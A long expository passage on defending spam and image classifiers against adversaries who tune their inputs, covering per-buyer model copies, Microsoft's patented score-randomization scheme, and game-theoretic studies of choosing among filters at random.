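Filters that work differently may offer more protection than filters that differ only in their training mail. Adding common words to spam moved SpamBayes's verdict towards "legitimate" but CRM114's further towards "spam", although both programs had the same mail to learn from. Wittel and Wu suspected that CRM114, which looks at sequences of words, had treated some of the random sequences as signs of spam. Graham likewise thought it would help if people used many different kinds of filter at once. But two programs are too few to show how often a message that gets past one filter also gets past another, and neither experiment ran the same tuned message through many users' filters.

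### Different copies of one model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured this kind of transfer more directly, using image classifiers, in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*. They consider a company that sells the same neural network to many buyers, for example inside self-driving cars. A malicious buyer can query his own copy up to about a million times, but has only one or a few chances to try an altered image on someone else's car. A spammer with a test account is in much the same position when other people have different filters.

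The seller could train a separate network for each buyer, using the same data but different random settings. This took more than an hour per copy, so Zhang and colleagues also made copies without any training, by adding a small component to the original network's output. In their most successful version, each buyer's secret key determines where this component creates steep "holes and bumps" in the network's scores. The attacker's search tends to end in a hole near his starting point that exists only in his copy. Another version pairs each class of image with a second, randomly chosen class. The attacker then has to change both scores, and the pairs differ between copies.

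They tested ten copies of each kind against each other with three attacks that use only the copy's verdict. The table gives the share of altered images that fooled one copy and also fooled another buyer's copy, from the least to the most successful attack.

| How the copies differ | Animals and vehicles | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 5.5–27.0% | 5.4–7.8% |
| Random pairs of classes | 20.5–34.0% | 7.9–19.8% |
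| Holes and bumps | 2.5–9.2% | 0.5–8.4% |
| Holes and bumps, with separate training | 2.5–5.3% | 0.1–2.3% |

The holes and bumps reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 94.5% on the images of animals and vehicles, and by half a percentage point on the traffic signs. If the copies had been identical, any altered image that fooled one would have fooled them all.

These rates would ruin a spammer. If only 5% of users received his tuned message, the $22,000 mailing would be worth $1,100. But the attacks are designed to find the smallest change that flips the verdict, so the altered image lies just across the boundary of the attacker's copy, and a slight difference in another copy is enough to stop it. A spammer can keep adding good words until his message scores 2 instead of 4.8, and the users' filters would then have to differ by more than 3 points to block it. Zhang and colleagues limited how far an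 image could change, while a spammer is limited only by the sales he loses by changing his message.

However, their copies share the same training data and design, which they say makes an attack much easier to repeat across copies than across unrelated models. Personal spam filters learn from different mail, so they may differ more from one another.

Neither method of making copies carries over directly to spam. The number of ways to pair up classes depends on how many there are, and a spam filter has only two, "spam" and "legitimate", which allows just two arrangements, including the original. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding dummy classes to allow more. The holes and bumps come from a technique for hiding watermarks in images, so a text filter would need a similar technique for text, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

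The copies are also vulnerable to buyers who cooperate. In the test, the colluders averaged the outputs of all their copies, which cancels much of the difference between them. They then attacked the average and kept only the images that fooled every copy. Their success rate against a new victim rose slowly but steadily with the number of copies. A spammer with several test accounts could similarly keep only the drafts that reach all of them. Those drafts probably get through because they contain words that nearly every user's filter treats as good.

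In *Adaptive Attractors*, Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023) tried to fix this. They found that when an image starts close to the boundary, the attack tends to cross the boundary of the original network, which all the copies share. They therefore made the holes and bumps stronger for inputs close to the boundary or far from it, and almost removed them in between. The colluders' success rate then levelled off at about 15%, even with forty copies, whereas with the old method it would eventually reach 100%. Accuracy on the animals and vehicles was also slightly better, at 95.1%.

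That figure comes from an attack that assumes the colluders have already reconstructed their copies. In a second test the colluders saw only verdicts, as a spammer does, and their success grew more slowly than against the old method. But this attack could handle at most ten copies, so Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the colluders' success would level off or keep rising. They also didn't test an attack built to get around the new method, though they argue that such an attack would get stuck.

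### How much of a provider's filter can be personal

In *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, Graham urged AOL and Microsoft to start every user with a filter based on mail that all their users had classified, instead of having each user train one from nothing. As few as 15 people in a million respond to spam, he argued, and they are probably also the people who won't bother to sort their mail. If their filters don't work, spam stays profitable and everyone keeps receiving it. A good starting filter would sort most of their mail correctly without any effort from them, and it could learn from the results.

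Starting every user with the same filter makes personal filters practical but also more alike. A spammer can tune his message to the shared starting filter, and it will work best on the users who have changed theirs least, who may well be the people most likely to buy from him. Graham's later idea of a cooperative list of spammy words, which would spare new users most of the training, would have a similar effect.

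Wittel and Wu thought that organizations would get better results from filters suited to each user, but that one filter for the whole system is easier to deploy and also easier to attack.

A provider can also combine the two by adding shared and personal weights in fixed proportions. Suppose the shared weight of "meeting" is −0.8, the second user's personal weight is −0.1, and the other words' weights are the same in both. If the two count equally, the combined weight of "meeting" is −0.45, the spam scores 5.15, and the filter blocks it. If the shared weight counts for 80%, the combined weight is −0.66, the spam scores 4.94, and it gets through. In this case the personal weight has to count for at least 29% to protect her. A provider that advertises personalized filtering may therefore still give a spammer nearly the same target everywhere if the personal share is small, and users can't see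 that share.

The developers of some recent spam tools apparently expect a message that reaches one Gmail inbox to reach most of the others. TheMailer's separate versions for each provider and SpamGPT's test mailboxes would be of little use if a provider's users had very different filters. But these are sales features, so they are weak evidence that such a message does reach most inboxes.

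## The case for adding random noise to the score

A personal filter has to learn from each user's mail. Goodman and colleagues proposed a way to vary verdicts without that training. Their 2003 design uses one filter for everybody and adds a small random number to each message's score before comparing it with the threshold. The patent describes the design in detail but includes no experiment.

The main aim of adding random noise was to leave the spammer unsure why a verdict had changed. Against a fixed filter, if he replaces "invoice" with "meeting" in a blocked message and it then arrives, he knows the new word made the difference. If the filter adds random numbers to the score, the message may have arrived by luck. Another aim was to stop him from finding a single message that gets through nearly every time.

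### A fresh number for every message

The simplest version is fresh noise, which adds a new random number to each message's score. Suppose the example filter adds a number between −0.5 and +0.5, with every value equally likely. The spammer's 5.6 draft never arrives, because the noise can lower its score only to 5.1. With "invoice" added, the draft scores 5.2 before noise and arrives 30% of the time. With "meeting" added instead, it scores 4.8 before noise and arrives 70% of the time.

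If a spammer tests each of these last two messages once, there is a 49% chance that only the one with "meeting" arrives, and he correctly concludes that "meeting" is the better word. There is a 9% chance that only the one with "invoice" arrives, and he concludes the opposite. In the other 42% of cases, both arrive or both fail, and he can't tell which word is better.

Goodman and colleagues still thought a purely random number was less effective than their other versions. A spammer who kept testing could eventually work out how likely his message was to get through, and then reverse engineer the filter or find a message that always passes.

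### Numbers that repeat

They propose making the noise repeatable. The filter calculates it from some feature of the message or its delivery, so repeating a test gives the same answer. They suggest several features the filter could use.

One option is to base the random number on the time. The filter could change it every 5 or 15 minutes, every few hours, or at irregular times such as 7:30 a.m. and 4:13 p.m. Goodman and colleagues describe a spammer who finds a message that passes, sends a few more copies to make sure, and then sends millions, by which time the number has changed. For example, his "invoice" message scores 4.9 and passes while the number is −0.3, but scores 5.3 and is blocked once the number changes to +0.1.

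Until the random number changes, though, the spammer faces a fixed filter with a slightly different threshold. In Lowd and Meek's trial, the attack with the fewest queries needed about 9,000. He would have to send ten messages a second to finish it within 15 minutes, but only one every 1.6 seconds to finish it within four hours. He can also test a message at the start of each period and send his mailing only while the message gets through, which is easier if the periods are long.

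The number can also depend on the recipient's address, display name or domain. If it is −0.3 for the spammer's test account and +0.4 for somebody else, the 4.8 message scores 4.5 in the test and 5.2 for the other person. Goodman and colleagues expected this to make testing more expensive, because one account no longer represents all the others. But a spammer with ten test accounts would probably notice that the results vary, since the 4.8 message would reach all ten only 3% of the time. Some spammers may have had far more accounts than that. In *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (2010), Microsoft alleged that the defendants in a lawsuit had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and used them to report spam as legitimate mail.

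Goodman and colleagues also suggested that a provider that recognises a spammer's test account could give it a low number, so that his spam nearly always reaches it. He would then model his mailing on messages that reach only his own account. This works only if the spammer has no other accounts to compare it with.

A third option is to calculate the number from the message itself with a hash function, which always turns the same text into the same random-looking number. A small change to the text produces an unrelated number. In Goodman and colleagues' example, a spammer adds "FREE!!!" to a blocked message, happens to get a favourable number, and wrongly concludes that the word makes his message look less like spam.

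They expected spammers to respond by varying words such as "the" and "on", which hardly affect the score. Each variant would get new random noise, and the spammer could average the results to remove it. They therefore proposed hashing only the features that contribute more than a set amount to the score, such as 0.01. Changing a neutral word then doesn't change the noise, and the spammer doesn't know which words the hash includes. The provider can also change which features it uses from time to time.

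Another weakness of hashing the whole message is that the number is the same for every recipient, so a text that passes once reaches everybody. The 5.2 message would never get past the fixed filter, but each variant of it has a 30% chance of getting a number low enough to pass. On average the spammer finds one after three or four tests, and can then send that exact text to a million people.

Hashing only the main features makes this harder, but how much harder depends on whether good words count as contributing features, which the patent leaves unclear. If they do, the spammer can easily get a new number by adding a good word with a weight just large enough to be included. If only words that raise the score count, he gets the same number as long as he keeps "pills", "free" and "click", so he can try out good words as if the filter were fixed.

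The table shows what each version does to a spammer whose 4.8 message has just passed a test.

| What the number depends on | Second test of the same message to the same account | Mailing of the same text to many people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh noise) | may give a different verdict | about 70% of copies arrive |
| Time | same verdict until the number changes | all copies arrive until the number changes, then all or none in each period |
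| Recipient | same verdict | about 70% of recipients get it |
| Whole message or its main features | same verdict | all copies arrive |

A provider can combine these, and Goodman and colleagues allow for that. If the random number depends on both the recipient and the message's main features, a text that gets through because of its number does so only for some people. The number can also depend on the sender's internet address, so that a test from one computer doesn't predict what will happen to mail from thousands of infected ones.

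The first claim in Microsoft's published patent application, by Goodman and colleagues, covered any component that uses randomness to hinder reverse engineering of a spam filter. The patent granted in 2009 is narrower, because all four of its independent claims require a hash of contributing features.

### How wide the noise has to be

Goodman and colleagues wanted the noise to affect only messages near the threshold. They warned that users could be upset if the filter occasionally let through obvious spam or marked obviously good mail as spam. Noise of ±0.5 makes the verdict uncertain only for messages that score between 4.5 and 5.5, which are three of the example filter's 32 possible messages.

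Limiting the noise gives the spammer a safe margin. If the noise can add at most 0.5, every message that scores below 4.5 before noise gets through. He adds "invoice" as well as "meeting", which lowers the score to 4.4, and the noise can raise it at most to 4.9. He therefore needs only one more word to get past noise of this size. Making the noise repeatable doesn't change this, because it still adds at most 0.5.

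Wider noise increases the margin the spammer needs, but it also lets through more spam that he hasn't adjusted. The table shows how often each version of his message arrives.

| Message | Score | Noise ±0.5 | Noise ±1 | Noise ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills, free, click | 5.6 | 0% | 20% | 35% |
| with "invoice" | 5.2 | 30% | 40% | 45% |
| with "meeting" | 4.8 | 70% | 60% | 55% |
| with both | 4.4 | 100% | 80% | 65% |

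With noise of ±1, a message has to score below 4 to be safe, so adding the two good words is no longer enough. The spammer could drop "click" and keep "meeting", for a score of 3.8. With noise of ±2 he has to get below 3, for example by dropping "free" and adding both good words, which gives 2.8. These changes hurt his sales pitch, but his original draft now reaches a fifth of inboxes with noise of ±1 and a third with ±2. Wider noise also blocks more legitimate mail.

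The example exaggerates the spammer's difficulty because it gives him only two good words. With an unlimited supply of words that each lowered the score by 0.3, he would need three against the fixed filter, four with noise of ±0.5, six with ±1 and nine with ±2. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer needed 29 of the strongest good words against naive Bayes and nine against maximum entropy. If the noise could raise the score by half as much as those words lower it, he would need roughly 15 more words against naive Bayes and five more against maximum entropy. In practice he would need slightly more than that, since he has already used the strongest ones.

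Adding a random number to the score leaves every word's weight unchanged, so each good word works equally well on all recipients, whereas personal filters can at least differ in which words they count as good.

If the noise had no fixed limit, no score would guarantee delivery, but a spammer could still lower a message's score until it almost always arrived. If the noise followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, the 4.4 message would arrive 88% of the time, and one that scored 3.5 would arrive 99.9% of the time.

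The effect also depends on where the filter adds the noise. Goodman and colleagues allow it either in the sum of the weights or in the probability that the sigmoid function produces from that sum. The example filter's threshold is 0.9933 as a probability. Adding noise of ±0.01 to the probability would let the most blatant spam, at almost exactly 1, through about 17% of the time, which is what they wanted to avoid. Adding noise to the sum works better for a filter with a high threshold. They also suggest multiplying the score by a factor such as 0.9 or 1.1. If the factor varied between those values, the example filter would behave much as it does with noise of ±0.5, and it would never block a message scoring below about 4.5.

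### A test on people

Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, tested whether noise confuses people trying to evade a filter. They recruited 265 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. In each task, participants had 20 attempts to rewrite a spam or phishing email so that it would pass a naive Bayes filter but stay close to the original. After each attempt, they saw whether the message had passed and, if so, a score for how close it was to the original. Their pay rose with their best score. In some tasks, chosen at random, the filter reversed its verdict 10% of the time, and the researchers didn't tell participants this beforehand.

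Adding noise lowered participants' average score from 26.87 to 20.29 and raised the share of attempts that the filter blocked from 77% to 82%. Participants improved with practice in both conditions, but the gap between the conditions appeared to widen. Each reversed verdict also raised the odds of failure on later attempts by about half.

The difference in blocked attempts is larger than it looks. If people had written the same messages in both conditions, reversing one verdict in ten would have lowered the blocked share from 77% to about 72%, because more messages were blocked than delivered. If the 82% blocked with noise counts the verdicts that participants actually received, the filter would have blocked about 90% of their messages without the reversals. The noise seems to have led them to write worse messages. They also made slightly fewer edits per attempt, which Ke and colleagues interpret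 as less exploration.

This is good evidence that random verdicts mislead people who test by hand, but the noise was different from Microsoft's. It affected every message, including the most obvious spam, so no score was far enough from the threshold to be safe, and even a perfect evasion would have failed 10% of the time. It would also have reduced the filter's accuracy from about 91% to 83%, so Ke and colleagues recommend adding only a little noise. The participants weren't spammers and had only 20 attempts, too few to repeat each test several times. Ke and colleagues assumed that people mostly evade filters by hand, but tools such as TheMailer now automate this.

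### Whether any provider used it

A patent shows that someone designed a method, but not that anyone built it or that it worked. There is no firm evidence that Hotmail, Outlook or any other large provider added random numbers to its spam scores.

Microsoft's descriptions suggest a filter without random noise. In an interview that Microsoft (2003) published five months after the patent filing, the head of its research division explained SmartScreen, the new filter in Hotmail, MSN 8 and Outlook 2003. It looked for more than 500,000 characteristics, calculated the probability that a message was spam, and marked the message if this reached "a specific threshold". He didn't mention randomness. Microsoft's *New ways we're fighting spam in Hotmail* later described the same kind of probability score. Neither account rules out noise, since a company that wants to mislead spammers has little reason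 to announce it. An outsider could hardly detect noise, because retraining or a change in the sender's reputation can also change the verdict on a message.

Microsoft kept pursuing the patent abroad. European Patent Office records list patents in Japan, South Korea and China from 2010, 2012 and 2013, and a second European application in 2012. The company evidently thought the idea worth owning, but companies also patent things they never use. Even if SmartScreen did use noise, this would reveal little about current filters. The email blogger Laura (2016) reports in *Microsoft deprecating SmartScreen filters* that Microsoft announced in September 2016 that it was retiring them.

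Google received patents in 2012 and 2014 for a related idea in web search, changing a page's rank in ways that look random, according to the trade publication Search Engine Journal. When someone manipulates a page to raise its rank, the rank may fall for some weeks before it rises. The search engine then watches whether the owner undoes the changes or makes more of them, since an ordinary author would probably not react. A mail provider could similarly use confusing verdicts to find out who is testing its filter. The article's author believes he saw the effects of Google's method, but this is weak evidence that Google used it because rankings change for many reasons.

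### Several filters instead of a random number

Goodman and colleagues also proposed replacing the single filter with several. The provider would train each one on a different part of its mail, leave out some data or features, or fix some weights by hand. One filter might look at common words and another at uncommon ones. The choice of filter could be random, or depend on the recipient, the time of day, or the size or hash of the message. For example, only some filters might be available at 3 a.m. The provider could also train a filter for each group of similar users, or run more than one filter on the same message.

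Using different filters addresses a weakness of adding random numbers to the score, because the filters can treat different words as good. Suppose "meeting" has no weight in a second filter that is otherwise the same as the first. The spammer's message scores 4.8 on the first and 5.6 on the second, and adding "meeting" ten more times won't help him with the second. He needs words that work on both, and he can't tell which filter produced the verdict he sees in his test account.

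Goodman and colleagues thought using several filters at once would make it "nearly impossible" to find one message that passes nearly every time. They gave no measurements, and the claim depends on how different the filters are. Filters trained on different samples of the same provider's mail would probably differ as little as one filter does before and after overnight retraining, and in that case the message with "meeting" would pass all of them.

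## The case for choosing at random among several filters

Goodman and colleagues proposed picking one of several filters for each message, but did not work out how different the filters have to be or how often to use each one. Both depend on how the spammer responds, so later researchers turned to game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

### Filtering as a game

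*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes filtering as a game between a provider, who chooses a filter, and a spammer, who chooses how to change his mail. In the paper's experiments, the provider gains 1 point for every correct verdict, loses 1 for every spam it delivers, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for every legitimate message it blocks. The spammer gains 20 points for every spam that gets through and, in the simplest version, loses 1 for each word he adds. He looks for the change that gets his message delivered with the smallest loss, and makes it only if he would lose less than he would gain.

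Dalvi and colleagues tested a naive Bayes filter on mail from a linguistics mailing list, which included 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of them when the simulated spammer changed nothing, and all 481 when he could add up to 20 words. They then built a filter that accounts for the attack. For each message that looks legitimate, it works out which blocked messages a spammer could have turned into this one, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. When the spammer could add words, the new filter missed 93 messages. When he replaced words with synonyms instead, naive Bayes missed 408 and the new filter missed 164.

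The new filter did this well because it knew exactly how the spammer would change his mail. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, retraining the provider's model each time. The provider's results kept alternating between two values. When the spammer added certain good words, the retrained model stopped treating them as good, so he dropped them. In the next round the model treated them as good again, and he went back to them.

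The two players never reached a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists if every change to a message either costs one unit or is impossible, but they left the general case open. Calculating an equilibrium is usually impractical because there are so many possible filters. The five words in the example allow 32 messages, and a filter could block or deliver each of them, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible filters.

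A provider that always uses the same filter has a further disadvantage, because the filter is already running when the spammer writes his message. A spammer who knows the filter can choose the best reply to it. If the provider instead picks a filter at random, a mixed strategy in game theory, the spammer can know only the probabilities and has to choose a message that does well on average. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, compare filtering to the older problem of a customs inspector and a smuggler. If an inspector can search the harbour one night a week and always picks Tuesday, a smuggler who knows this can come on another night. If the inspector picks the night at random, the smuggler runs a one-in-seven risk whenever he comes, even if he knows how the inspector chooses.

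### A spammer who doesn't know which boundary applies

In 2008 Biggio and colleagues applied this idea to filters with a small example. A provider has two filters and uses each half of the time. Both would block the spammer's original message. Changing it enough to get past the first filter costs him 3, and changing it enough to get past both costs 6. If the message gets through, he gains 5. The table shows what he earns after costs.

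| Spammer's choice | First filter, and he knows it | Second filter, and he knows it | He knows only that each is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay 3 | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Pay 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If the spammer knows that the first filter is in use, he can pay 3 to change his message, earn 5 when it gets through, and make a profit of 2. If he knows only that each filter is used half of the time, the same change earns him 2.5 on average, which is less than it costs. His best choice is then to leave the message unchanged, and both filters block it.

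The provider could also have stopped him by always using the second filter, but that filter blocks more legitimate mail. Choosing between the filters with equal probability blocks the legitimate messages that lie between the two boundaries only half of the time. In this example the provider can use the second, stricter filter even less often. If it uses that filter with probability q, paying 3 earns the spammer 5(1 − q) − 3, which is negative once q is above 0.4.

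Random choice stops protecting users when spam becomes more profitable. If the spammer gains 8 instead of 5, paying 3 to get past one filter earns him 1 on average, but paying 6 to get past both earns him 2 for certain. If each filter is equally likely to be used, paying 6 is his best option whenever he gains more than 6. The random choice then has no effect on his mail, but it still determines whether legitimate messages between the two boundaries are blocked.

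Biggio and colleagues also argue more generally that a spammer who doesn't know which filter applies undervalues changes that would work and overvalues changes that would fail. He may not make a change that would have got his message through, or he may spend money on one that doesn't help. He may even change a message that would have arrived so that the filter blocks it. They warn that too much randomness can cancel this benefit, because the provider will sometimes pick a poor filter.

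The example assumes that a change costs the spammer the same whether or not the message arrives. This makes sense if the cost is his time. But if the change weakens his sales pitch, he loses sales only on the copies that people receive. A cost of 3 then reduces the value of each delivered copy from 5 to 2. If half of the copies get through, he earns an average of 1 per copy sent, so he still sends the altered message.

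### The experiment with SpamAssassin

Biggio and colleagues tested the idea on the TREC 2007 collection, which contains 25,220 legitimate messages and 50,199 spam messages. They used SpamAssassin with all 619 of its rules and the default threshold, and trained its Bayes filter on the first 10,000 messages. They then created 100 sets of rule weights, each by training a linear filter on the rules' scores for 1,000 messages drawn at random from the next 10,000. The training counted a blocked legitimate message as 100 times worse than a delivered spam. They chose samples of 1,000 because these gave filters that differed from one another but were still accurate. They tested the filters on the remaining 55,419 messages.

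The simulated spammer gained 5 for each spam that got through. He could lower any rule's score to any value that rule can give, and he lost 1 for each point he removed. In one condition, he knew which of the 100 sets the provider was using. In the other, he knew only the 100 sets and that each was equally likely to be in use.

| Weights and attack | Spam delivered | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
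| SpamAssassin's default weights, no attack | 9.78% | 0.15% |
| One of the 100 sets, no attack | 0.97% | 0.69% |
| One of the 100 sets, spammer knows which | 19.55% | 0.69% |
| One of the 100 sets, spammer knows only the candidates | 11.21% | 0.69% |

Hiding the choice of filter cut the rise in spam delivery from 18.6 percentage points to 10.2. Biggio and colleagues consider this a pessimistic estimate of the defence, because a real spammer would have to guess the candidate filters. They also let the simulated spammer use the test messages themselves to work out his best changes.

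The new weights blocked 4.6 times as much legitimate mail as the default ones. The weights caused this, not the random choice, since an average set blocks just as much when used alone. But the share of legitimate mail blocked varied between sets, with a standard deviation of 0.37 percentage points, and a provider that chooses at random uses the bad sets as often as the good ones. Biggio and colleagues did not attack SpamAssassin's default weights, so their figures don't show whether the random choice would beat those weights against the same spammer. They also did not compare the 100 sets with a single set trained on all 10,000 messages.

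The simulation also changed scores directly instead of altering real emails, because devising changes to suit 619 rules was not feasible. This helps the simulated spammer, because some rules are hard to avoid in practice. The price of one unit per point is a guess, for lack of better information. If changes were cheaper, more messages would be worth altering enough to get past nearly all of the 100 sets.

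The game also lasted only one round. The spammer sent no test messages, and the provider never retrained. Under those conditions, choosing a new set of weights for every message gives the same result as choosing one set in secret and keeping it, since in both cases the spammer knows only the probability of each set. The experiment therefore supports secrecy as much as randomness. The two methods differ once the spammer can send repeated test messages, because his tests give consistent results if the filter never changes.

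### When to split evenly and when not to randomize

In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) asked how often a provider should use each of two filters when one is more accurate. They first argued that if a provider can efficiently train a filter from examples of spam and legitimate mail, a spammer can train a copy from examples of the filter's verdicts. Their argument covers any type of filter that can be trained efficiently, unlike the earlier proofs by Lowd and Meek and by Nelson and colleagues, but it assumes that the spammer sees many verdicts.

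A random choice between two filters makes the copy less accurate. The best the spammer can do is copy the filter that the provider uses more often, and his copy is wrong whenever the other filter decides and the two disagree. The share of verdicts that his copy gets wrong is

Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

where Δ is the share of messages on which the filters disagree and p is the probability of using the first one. If they disagree on 3% of messages and the provider uses each half of the time, his copy is wrong on 1.5%. That is small because two accurate filters can't disagree often. If one is wrong on 1% of mail and the other on 2%, they disagree on at most 3%.

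Vorobeychik and Li confirmed this on the Enron email collection. They split the features into two groups, trained a filter on each, and chose between them at random. This made the filters harder to copy when the training set was small. With more training data, the filters became more alike and the advantage faded.

They then compared two kinds of attack. In a targeted attack, the spammer looks for one message that gets past the filter he has copied. Vorobeychik and Li assume that this message also gets past the other filter with probability 1 − Δ, where Δ is the share of mail on which the two filters disagree. The provider's best strategy is then to use each filter half of the time, however much their accuracy differs, because the spammer would attack whichever one it favoured. With an even split, his message gets through with probability 1 − Δ/2, or 98.5% of the time if the filters disagree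 on 3% of mail. More accurate filters must agree more often, so choosing between them at random helps less.

The 98.5% figure assumes that filters agree about a spammer's altered message as often as they agree about ordinary mail. This was not true of the image classifiers that Zhang and colleagues tested. Their copies with holes and bumps were accurate enough that any two must have agreed on at least 89% of ordinary images of animals and vehicles, yet an altered image that fooled one copy rarely fooled another. If spam filters behaved like that, choosing between two with equal probability would let the spammer's message through about 55% of the time. But a spammer can move his message well past the boundary between spam and legitimate mail. In the extreme case, which Vorobeychik and Li also consider, he knows both filters well enough to write a message that passes both, and no choice of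 probabilities stops him.

An indiscriminate attack disrupts verdicts across a broad range of messages rather than targeting particular ones. Suppose it makes the provider wrong on 30% of the messages it would otherwise judge correctly. A filter with a normal error rate of 1% is then wrong on 30.7% of mail, and one with a normal error rate of 2% is wrong on 31.4%. Choosing between the two at random gives an error rate in between, so the provider should use the better filter. Vorobeychik and Li found exceptions, mainly when the less accurate filter is much harder to attack. Using that filter half of the time can then lead the attacker to target it.

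They write that attacks in spam "tend towards indiscriminate", whereas phishing aimed at particular people is more targeted, so their advice to most mail providers would be not to randomize. That may be right for spammers who never test their mail, but the targeted model better fits a spammer with a test mailbox. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, use getting one specific spam email past the filter as their example of a targeted attack. A spammer who adjusts a draft until it gets through is doing this, even if he then sends it to a million people.

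### Random thresholds and random weights

Dritsoula and colleagues let the provider choose among all possible filters instead of two. In their game, the sender is an attacker with some fixed probability and an ordinary user otherwise. The attacker earns a reward that depends on his message and loses a fixed amount if the provider detects him. The provider loses what the attacker gains, plus something for each false alarm. The attacker and the provider choose at the same time.

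They found that the provider has to randomize, but only among a small set of simple rules. Each rule ranks messages by how much they would earn the attacker and blocks everything above a threshold. The attacker imitates ordinary users, but only with messages that pay him well.

Suppose the spammer earns 2 from "pills" alone, 3 from "pills, free" and 5 from "pills, free, click", and detection costs him 4. If the provider always blocked only the longest message, he would always send "pills, free". At equilibrium, he earns the same from every message that he uses, so the provider has to block the more profitable ones more often. If it never blocks "pills", it has to block "pills, free" 25% of the time and the longest message 75% of the time, so that each earns him 2 on average. It can do this with a random threshold that blocks none of the three messages 25% of the time, only the longest 50%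 of the time, and both longer messages 25% of the time. The probability of placing the threshold just below a message is proportional to the extra reward that the message brings over the next shorter one, as in the general pattern that Dritsoula and colleagues describe.

Their attacker keeps his reward even if the provider detects him. Their example is malware in an app store, which may earn money before anyone removes it. A blocked spam message earns nothing, which changes the numbers but not the reasoning. If the spammer lost nothing else when blocked, the provider would have to block "pills, free" a third of the time and the longest message 60% of the time to hold his average reward to 2. Either way, the provider needs to know how much each wording is worth to the spammer. Ordinary filters learn which words are typical of spam, but those words aren't necessarily profitable.

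In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) kept the usual linear filter but made its weights random. The provider chooses an average and a spread for each weight, and the spammer chooses an average and a spread for his changes to each message. They proved that an equilibrium exists if both players' expected losses vary continuously and have a suitable convex shape. They also gave stricter conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium, but warned that enforcing these can weaken the filter.

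They tested the method on the TREC 2007 mail, with 1,000 words as features, 1,000 training messages and about 2,000 test messages. They compared it with an ordinary linear filter and two filters designed to withstand attack, setting each to block 1% of legitimate mail. The simulated spammer knew the filter perfectly and could change a limited number of words. Without an attack, all four did about equally well. As the spammer changed more words, the randomized filter and one of the three fixed filters held up better than the other two.

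Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute this to more even weights. In the example filter, "meeting" alone gets the 5.6 draft delivered. If "meeting" and "invoice" each counted −0.6, one word would lower the score only to 5.0, which the filter still blocks, so the spammer would need both. This benefit doesn't depend on chance, and a filter with fixed weights also held up. Assuming a spammer with perfect knowledge also leaves out any benefit from keeping him uncertain. Rota Bulò and colleagues left open how much the randomness itself contributes.

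### Whether one fixed filter could do as well

The best random filter can't be worse than the best fixed one, because a fixed filter is a special case of a random one. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, a 2021 paper, defines a randomized classifier as one that assigns each input a probability for every possible verdict, and treats a fixed classifier as one that gives a single verdict a probability of 1. Theorists disagree about when the best random filter is better than the best fixed one.

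Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argue that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers performs better in the worst case. In their model, the attacker can change each input by a small amount but incurs a penalty for doing so. They prove that the game between attacker and defender has no equilibrium in which both use fixed strategies. For example, suppose an email provider blocks every message with a spam score of 5 or more. Spammers will alter messages that score slightly above 5 to bring them just under it, and leave their other messages alone. Most mail just under 5 may then be spam, so the provider does better to block that too, and the spammers then do better to change their messages differently. Whatever fixed filter the provider chooses, the spammers can respond in a way that gives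 it a reason to change again.

Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Against one strong attack, it classified 55% of the images correctly, compared with 42% for a leading method that trains a single classifier on attacked images. Against another, the figures were 53% and 35%. The theorem doesn't apply directly to spam, because their attacker can alter inputs of every class, while a spammer can't alter other people's legitimate mail.

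There is a simple argument against choosing at random. Suppose a provider has ten filters and picks one at random for each message. It could instead use a voting rule, which blocks any message that at least k of the ten filters would block, where k is a fixed number from 1 to 10. Suppose also that the spammer can change his message up to some limit without loss, and that four of the ten filters block the best version he can write. A random choice delivers that version 60% of the time. Six of the ten voting rules also deliver it, since only the rules that require four votes or fewer block it. The same holds for legitimate mail. If two filters would block a newsletter, a random choice blocks it 20% of the time, and two of the ten voting rules block it.

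On both kinds of mail, the random choice therefore does exactly as well as the average of the ten voting rules. As long as changes are free, at least one fixed rule must then be as good as choosing at random or better, however the provider weighs lost mail against delivered spam.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss*, a 2024 paper, gives a related method for turning any randomized classifier into a fixed one. The method draws a set of random settings in advance, keeps them, and always follows their majority verdict. The number of settings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has, so squaring the options doubles the settings needed. With high probability, the fixed classifier's error under attack stays closely related to that of the random one. One reason to want a fixed classifier is that important decisions should give the same answer each time for the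 same input.

The voting argument fails if changing a message costs the spammer something, as the example with two boundaries shows. With two filters, a vote can block a message if either filter blocks it or only if both do. The table compares these two rules with choosing either filter with equal probability, when crossing the first boundary costs 3 and crossing both costs 6.

| | Block if either filter does | Block only if both do | Choose at random |
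|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate mail between the boundaries that is blocked | all | none | half |
| Spam delivered, gain of 5, spammer always pays | none | all | none |
| Spam delivered, gain of 8, spammer always pays | all | all | all |
| Spam delivered, gain of 5, spammer pays only if delivered | none | all | half |
| Spam delivered, gain of 8, spammer pays only if delivered | all | all | half |

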